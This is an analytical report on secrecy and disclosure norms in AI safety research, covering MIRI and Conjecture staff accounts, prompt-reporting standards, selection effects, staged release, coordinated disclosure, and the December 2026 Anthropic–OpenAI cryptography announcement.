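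Other members of the team remembered the year differently. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found the secrecy requirements basically reasonable and said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life, but he thought communication problems with Soares had roughly halved the team's speed. Peter Barnett thought they had lost several months to work that Soares did not consider promising. Both problems could have arisen in a completely open project. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and the lack of concrete problems to solve.

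### Strain on staff

Conjecture was ambivalent about making secrecy easier on its employees. Its notes include the view that the difficulty "should be embraced", because measures to relieve it might make leaks more likely. The company did not want employees to lose social standing for keeping a secret, and two colleagues offered to listen to anyone who preferred not to confide in the founders. Conjecture has not published anything on how staff coped.

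Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, gives an earlier and more critical account in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She recalls that staff were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, because an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. They had to go to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor also felt pressured not to publish a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive. Soares believed that Taylor was reporting these memories truthfully but felt misunderstood in some of the conversations she described. The rule against asking could plausibly have caused both duplicated work and isolation, though Taylor gives no example of a project it delayed.

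One person in the discussion of Kwa's account had heard from a few people that MIRI's confidentiality had harmed them and had been fairly paralysing for some. The Lightcone reader who criticised Conjecture's slow approvals said that secrecy had personally harmed them a great deal. These anecdotes can't show how common such harm is, and no survey compares staff at secretive and open alignment groups.

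### Access to base-model tools and skills

There is even less evidence about the techniques themselves. Nobody recorded how many alignment researchers gave up on the awkward public version of Loom, or what they would have done with one of the newer, restricted versions. Rough software and the months of practice that janus thought necessary may have put off more people than any deliberate restriction did.

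OpenAI's limits on access to the GPT-4 base model were a firmer barrier. In January 2023, a forum user asked whether private research at companies had already made independent safety research ineffective. The user worried that interpretability researchers were studying outdated models and that their results might not apply to larger or newer ones. Infohazard policies at small safety groups did not cause this problem and could not have solved it.

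Released models provide the best evidence of how much access helps researchers. The anonymous critics thought EleutherAI had mostly failed to advance AI safety, but they credited its open models with enabling some valuable safety research. Researchers used GPT-J, a base model, in a well-known study of how to locate and edit facts inside a network, and Jacob Steinhardt's academic group used it widely. Without GPT-J, they might have found another model, but probably not one as large that they could examine freely in mid-2021. Withholding a prompt or an interface should usually hinder other researchers less than withholding a trained model, because prompts and interfaces are much easier to recreate.

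### Private sharing networks

Sharing with trusted colleagues might avoid many of these problems. In September 2022, about five weeks after Conjecture published its policy, a writer called porby posted about private sharing and coordination in alignment research. The January 2023 post was partly meant to draw attention to porby's post. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* recommends a central organisation where the best researchers could speak freely with each other but keep their work from outsiders. Its writer thought MIRI had not lived up to its potential in this role.

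In MIRI's 2018 plan, Soares had similarly wanted to be able to share particular findings with other closed safety groups, and had invited outside researchers working on the same problems to get in touch or join. But Kwa's team was wary even of other alignment researchers, because it feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread through them to OpenAI and speed up capabilities research.

Kwa later put rough numbers on this fear. He guessed a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful for capabilities. If it was, he gave it a 15% chance of spreading when the team was careful, and 50% if they talked to many people but did not publish. Multiplying the chance that it was useful by the chance that it would spread gives the chance of harm. Earlier, when he was more confident in the methods, he would have put the chance that they were useful at 45%.

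| Chance that the ideas help capabilities | Team is careful | Team talks widely in private |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (later guess) | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 45% (earlier guess) | 6.8% | 22.5% |

Talking widely would add about five percentage points of risk on the later guess and 16 on the earlier one. Kwa stressed that the numbers were very rough and that a 10% chance is hard to tell from a 1% chance in such cases. But the team would also have heard criticism like Shlegeris's much sooner. Kwa concluded that they should have shared more. He also thought they could have worked openly until they began getting impressive results and then gone private, since a breakthrough was unlikely to happen all at once.

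That plan suits slow theoretical work better than prompting, where the first impressive result may be the whole technique. A single leak is also enough to expose a prompt. By Conjecture's formula, if 50 people in a network each have a 99% chance of keeping a prompt secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is 61%. A smaller network is safer, but it offers less criticism and is more likely to leave out newcomers, who often need the most help and have had the least time to earn trust.

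To find out whether private sharing is worth the trouble, a network could ask its members to record each time a shared prompt or tool saved them work and estimate the hours saved. It could also record when the same technique appeared in public. Without such records, the assumption that private sharing preserves most of the benefit of publication is a guess.

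## Comparing these norms with open-science expectations

Sharing a prompt only with trusted colleagues conflicts with open science, the practice of publishing methods, data and code so that anyone can check a result and build on it. Supporters of open science accept some exceptions, and the most established come from computer security. Security researchers who keep a flaw secret usually do so for a limited time while somebody fixes it, but a prompt that makes models reason better has no equivalent of a fix.

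### What a prompting study should disclose

Some of the most detailed reporting rules come from software engineering. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) separates what a study must report from what it should report. The 22 researchers last revised the guidelines in June 2026.

A study must report the exact model version, the date of the experiment, every setting the researchers changed, and all the prompts, including the rules for filling in any templates. If a prompt contains worked examples, the study must explain how the researchers chose them. Researchers should also publish their code where the law allows, along with full logs of prompts and answers and an account of how they developed the prompts. If they used an agent, they must describe its parts and tools.

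For the invented exam-script prompt, this would mean publishing its exact text and spacing, the dated version of the model, the temperature, and the model's answers to all 200 problems. The spacing matters because formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points in research that Baltes and colleagues cite.

Even with all these details, a second group may not get identical answers. At temperature zero, small rounding differences in the hardware can still change one token and then everything after it. Companies also update models without renaming them.

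For this reason, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends looking for a similar spread of results instead of identical output. Researchers run the task several times and report how much the results vary. A replication succeeds if its result falls within a margin set beforehand, such as two standard deviations from the original average. If the exam-script prompt averaged 52% with a standard deviation of 2 points, another group would replicate the result with 49% but not with 40%.

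Published papers often fall short of these standards. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) examined 286 papers from three leading software engineering conferences.

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The name of the model | 92% |
| At least one setting, such as temperature | 70% |
| The wording of prompts | 70% |
| Reasons for the prompt's design | 59% |
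| Results for different versions of a prompt | 44% |
| Prompt wording as a possible source of error | 23% |
| The exact model version | 16% |

Korn and colleagues also surveyed 105 people who review papers for these conferences. The reviewers expected considerably more information than authors were providing, especially on model versions and the reasons for a prompt's design.

Publishing a study's materials doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce its results. Baltes and colleagues describe an audit of 85 papers from 2024, of which 18 used OpenAI models and provided materials for a rerun. Only five sets were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Researchers have more to preserve when they study agents and other multi-step systems. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) propose a short reporting standard for these systems that covers prompts, intermediate records,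 copies of retrieved documents, and the settings of any model that graded the answers.

Machine learning conferences are less demanding. NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejects papers that omit its checklist on reproducibility and ethics, according to a copy of the checklist's instructions. But in 2025 it told reviewers that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason for rejection. NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to submit code for their main experiments but doesn't require it. It is also piloting a track for reproducibility studies in 2026, which gives researchers some credit for checking other people's work.

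A group that publishes a score but keeps the prompt secret breaks the written open-science guidelines, but about 30% of the software engineering papers that Korn and colleagues examined didn't give the wording of their prompts either. Most of those omissions were probably due to habit or lack of space rather than a decision to keep the prompts secret.

### Hand-picked outputs

Selection deserves its own line in a report, particularly for tools like Loom. Suppose a base model writes a correct short proof 5% of the time. A researcher generates 50 proofs, finds a correct one and prints it. The chance of getting at least one correct proof in 50 is

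1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A reader who sees only the printed proof may conclude that the model usually succeeds, when it fails 19 times in 20. If another researcher prints the first output of a model that succeeds 40% of the time, the better model is more likely to look like a failure.

Choosing at every step has a much larger effect. Suppose a text needs ten good passages in a row, and each continuation has an even chance of being good. Without selection, the model produces all ten about once in a thousand tries. If a user sees five continuations at each step and can always recognise a good one, the chance rises to 73%. The model wrote the finished text, but much of the ability to produce it came from the user. An honest report would include how many continuations the user saw at each step, who chose among them, and on what basis.

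The same problem arises when researchers choose between prompts. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 200 questions each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 40%. If the errors are independent, luck alone will push the best score to about 46%. Testing the winning prompt on new questions would remove this advantage, but readers can only ask for that test if they know about the other 19 prompts.

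Korn and colleagues explain that they asked three models which papers belonged in their sample and kept any paper that at least one model chose. Another rule would have produced a different sample from the same answers. In a trial against human judgements, their rule caught 98% of the relevant papers, compared with 95% for the best single model. But about a third of the papers it kept were irrelevant, so people still had to check them.

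### Exceptions that researchers already accept

Baltes and colleagues let researchers withhold prompts to protect privacy or honour an agreement with a company, as long as they publish summaries and representative examples. They also accept that a study of a secret system can be useful, but the less outsiders can inspect, the less useful the study is. But they require researchers to disclose scientific instruments fully, even when researchers can't disclose what they are studying.

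That distinction is awkward for safety evaluators. A prompt is the object of study in a paper about it, but it becomes an instrument when an evaluator uses it to measure a dangerous ability. ARC Evals' agents were instruments, so under these rules the team should have published the agents' details with its first report.

Staged release is a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It then released them in steps, ending with the largest in November. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security.

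Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding the original was futile. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first argued that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said they carried dangers and that this was a reason for more openness, because researchers needed access to prepare defences.

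A group can release a prompt in stages, even though prompts don't come in different sizes as models do. It can publish the prompt's score first, then the idea behind it, then the wording. ARC Evals did something similar when it released its findings months before its prompts. Staging is useful only if somebody, such as another evaluator, uses the time between releases.

Another compromise is to offer access through an interface instead of a download. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, letting customers use the model through its servers without receiving the weights. A group could run a secret prompt the same way, by accepting questions and returning only answers. It could then refuse suspicious users or shut the service down. But it would have to hide the intermediate steps, because they could reveal the prompt. Users would also have to trust the group with their questions.

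Companies now combine staged release with selective access. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, September 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but initially limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw privately tells whoever can fix it, and usually sets a date for publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. This gives the company time to protect its users but prevents it from ignoring the problem indefinitely.

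This arrangement is harder to apply to flaws in AI models. The same weakness may affect models from several companies, so the finder has to decide whom to tell. Fixing it may require more training, and a filter that blocks one version of an attack may miss the next. Users who have downloaded a model may never install a corrected version. These are reasons for flexible deadlines, but the basic approach still works because somebody is responsible for the model and wants to fix it.

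For a prompt that improves reasoning in general, the "affected party" would be a model developer. Telling the developer first would help it test its models properly, but would also give the technique to the people most able to turn it into a more powerful product. A safety group that fears faster capabilities progress would be giving early access to the main source of that progress.

### Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

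Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing research does more to help people misuse it or to help people prevent the misuse. They think publishing software flaws often helps defenders more, because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and distribute it automatically. Attackers may also find the flaw on their own, so secrecy may not protect anyone for long.

Other knowledge can favour attackers. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Fixing the weakness would have been expensive because owners around the world would have had to replace their locks by hand. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but the researcher came from computer security, where publishing a weakness is normal.

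Shevlane and Dafoe judge a publication partly by what attackers and defenders would have known without it and by whether each group can use it. They also ask how many people will work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. The table applies these questions to a software flaw and to a reasoning prompt.

| Question | Typical software flaw | Prompt that improves reasoning |
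|---|---|---|
| Would others find it anyway? | Often | Often, if many people use the same model |
| Who can use it? | People with some technical skill, or anyone if the attack code is public | Anyone with access to the model |
| Can defenders remove the danger? | Usually, with a patch | No, because a capable model still responds to it |
| How quickly does a defence spread? | Often automatically | There is no general defence to distribute |
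| What do defenders gain? | The information they need for the patch | Faster research and more accurate tests |

On these criteria, a reasoning prompt looks riskier to publish than a software flaw, because no patch can protect against faster AI research. But a software flaw is useful mainly for attacks and repairs, whereas most people who copy the prompt will use it for ordinary work. It is also hard to decide who counts as an attacker, since an AI company may use the same prompt to build a stronger model and to test it for dangerous abilities.

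Shevlane and Dafoe don't claim their framework covers this. They limit it mainly to deliberate misuse and leave out the wider benefits of science and broad effects such as military instability. In an appendix, they suggest extending it to people who cause harm through negligence or because they put other goals first. A company that neglects safety in a race would fit that description. The question would then be whether publication helps careless developers more than careful ones, which is close to Leake's concern about alignment and capabilities.

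They also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who could use a discovery but are unlikely to make it themselves. Publication makes the most difference to this group. For a one-sentence prompt, the zone includes people with almost no skill. Large AI companies may fall outside it because they already have the idea, as OpenAI did with chain-of-thought. Publishing such a prompt would mainly help small companies, hobbyists, academics and independent safety researchers. If a technique were unusual enough that even the large companies lacked it, the zone would include them too, and the potential harm would be much greater.

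The form of release changes who benefits. Working code helps less skilled users most, so publishing the idea of Loom without its code would have held back beginners more than companies.

The framework conflicts most directly with the estimates in earlier sections over whether it matters that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers often use this argument to defend a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ignore it and choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. Christiano's method of counting days of acceleration takes it into account, because the harm depends on how soon others would publish.

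A conference writing rules for thousands of authors should ignore the excuse that someone else will publish the prompt anyway, since every author could use it. A single researcher can take that likelihood into account, because they can't control other authors and withholding a prompt that will appear next week achieves almost nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe do count the chance that attackers will discover a prompt for themselves, so even under their rule a very obvious prompt is less dangerous to publish.

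"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Its examples are mainly fake text and imitated voices, which exploit human trust, and that is hard to patch. The conclusion applies well to a prompt that helps criminals deceive people, but it gives much weaker support for hiding a prompt that makes a model better at arithmetic.

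### What researchers say about review before publication

Machine learning researchers seem more open to review than the usual practice of posting papers immediately suggests. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Most thought machine learning institutions should review work for possible harms before publication.

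Researchers can support a review without accepting a veto. A reviewer might only ask the author to add a warning or remove a dangerous example, which is far milder than Conjecture's unanimous vote. The survey also dates from 2019, before ChatGPT and before most of these researchers had reason to think a prompt could be dangerous. Their views may have changed in either direction since.

Cotra's 2023 survey is newer and closer to the subject, but its 30 respondents worked on existential risk and answered a question about funding. Korn and colleagues asked a more typical group of researchers about prompts, and those reviewers wanted fuller reporting. None of these surveys covered whether a group should be allowed to publish a score while withholding the prompt that produced it.

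### Safety secrecy and commercial secrecy

Large AI companies also withhold techniques to stay ahead of competitors. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. The embargo had an end date, unlike Conjecture's secret projects. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that publishing had become harder.

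A company can have both safety and commercial motives for the same decision. When OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, it mentioned competitive advantage as well as its wish to monitor the model. In September 2026, Axios described both OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to reassure governments about risk while persuading investors that their businesses were growing fast. Restricting a model's strongest abilities may protect the public and also advertise those abilities.

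How a group shares a secret is better evidence of its motive than the reasons it states. A group concerned about safety should be willing to show the technique to a rival's safety team or a government institute that can protect it, and have little reason to keep hiding it once it is widely known. A group protecting its business will prefer to share with paying customers, and may share nothing with a rival's safety team. By this test, ARC Evals' offer of its unpublished material to other evaluators looks motivated by safety, while the DeepMind embargo, as the Financial Times described it, looks commercial.

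*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes separating the two kinds of information by who receives them. Companies would tell only governments how they build and use their models, since much of this is commercially sensitive. They would share information about risks and safety measures with governments, independent experts and other developers, but a developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own.

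A prompt that draws out a dangerous ability fits partly in both categories. It is evidence of a risk, which other developers should know about, but it also shows how to get more from a model. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the same overlap for alignment techniques and don't draw an exact line. A company would probably classify such a prompt itself, and it could easily call a commercial secret a safety secret. An outside reviewer with access to the prompt could catch this.

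### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

A recent, much larger case combined secrecy with an outside check. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods, or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

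Anyone running an affected system can protect it without knowing the attack method by switching to the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography. These standards use different mathematics to resist quantum computers, and the weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, publishing the details now would help attackers a great deal and add little to the existing defence.

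The switch takes time, however, because so many systems use the old methods. A company can often patch a flaw in its own software within weeks, but here the "affected party" includes banks, governments and website owners around the world. The statement gave no date for publishing the method. A fixed 90-day deadline would have been reckless, but a date linked to progress on the switch would have let outsiders hold the companies accountable.

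The warnings were confusing at first. On 2 December the National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to the new standards. The same day, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

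Investors were also guessing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity stocks rose. It presents the joint statement as an attempt to calm people after a week of mixed messages. A partial disclosure can cause more alarm than a full one because people fill in the missing details themselves.

The announcement may also have encouraged attackers by showing that a search with AI can succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to this concern by pointing out that American companies aren't the only ones doing such research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which also suggests that others could, though the companies didn't say in the statement whether they had found the same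 ones.

Outsiders had some reason to believe the claim. The Record reported that the US government had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But independent academics still couldn't check it or judge whether the companies had described its severity correctly.

Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous findings. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), researchers can share the code for an attack like the one on HAWK so that anyone can confirm it recovers keys. A subtler improvement is harder to verify. Even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right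 statement.

A group with a secret prompt could offer a weaker version of the HAWK test. Outsiders would choose 200 new problems and a public model, and the group would return the model's answers without revealing the prompt. A large improvement over ordinary prompts would support the group's claim. But the group might have used a stronger model or solved some problems by hand, so a trusted person would need to watch the test.

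The cryptography case is a poor precedent for keeping such a prompt secret indefinitely. The companies withheld the method while other people replaced what was broken. With a general reasoning prompt, there is nothing to replace, so the group would need another reason to choose a particular length of delay. It could be to let evaluators retest current models before everyone has the prompt, which might take a few weeks or months.

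### The norms side by side

The table compares what happens by default and who can change it. Conjecture's rules are those for a project that might advance capabilities.

| Norm | Default | Who decides | Time limit | Outside check | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open science | Publish the method with the result | Authors, within a conference's or journal's rules | At publication | Peer reviewers and anyone who repeats the work | Authors can answer reviewers |
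| Staged release of GPT-2 | Release smaller versions first | OpenAI | None fixed in advance; about nine months in practice | Outsiders could study the released versions | No formal route |
| Access through an interface | Allow use but keep the system private | The provider | Usually none | Users can test answers but not inspect the system | Depends on the provider |
| Coordinated disclosure | Tell the affected party, then publish | The finder, in discussion with that party | Often 30 to 90 days | The affected party confirms the flaw | The affected party can ask for more time |
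| December 2026 statement | Announce the finding but withhold the method | The companies, in consultation with the US government | None announced | US and British agencies | None announced |
| Conjecture's 2022 policy | Start the project as secret | All project members, then trusted outsiders | None | The outsiders vote on publication | None against one member's refusal |

Conjecture's policy has the strongest barrier to publication but no deadline. If one member refuses, the outside reviewers never get to decide whether the refusal was reasonable. Under coordinated disclosure, a finder who can't reach an agreement with the affected company can publish when the deadline passes.

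Without a deadline, a prompt can stay secret because nobody reviews the decision to withhold it. A group could instead withhold each prompt for a fixed period, such as six months, and require a new decision to extend it. An outside reviewer could hear objections from colleagues who wanted to publish sooner. The group might still release something harmful if it forgot to extend the period, so this arrangement suits ordinary reasoning prompts better than techniques that directly help someone carry out an attack.
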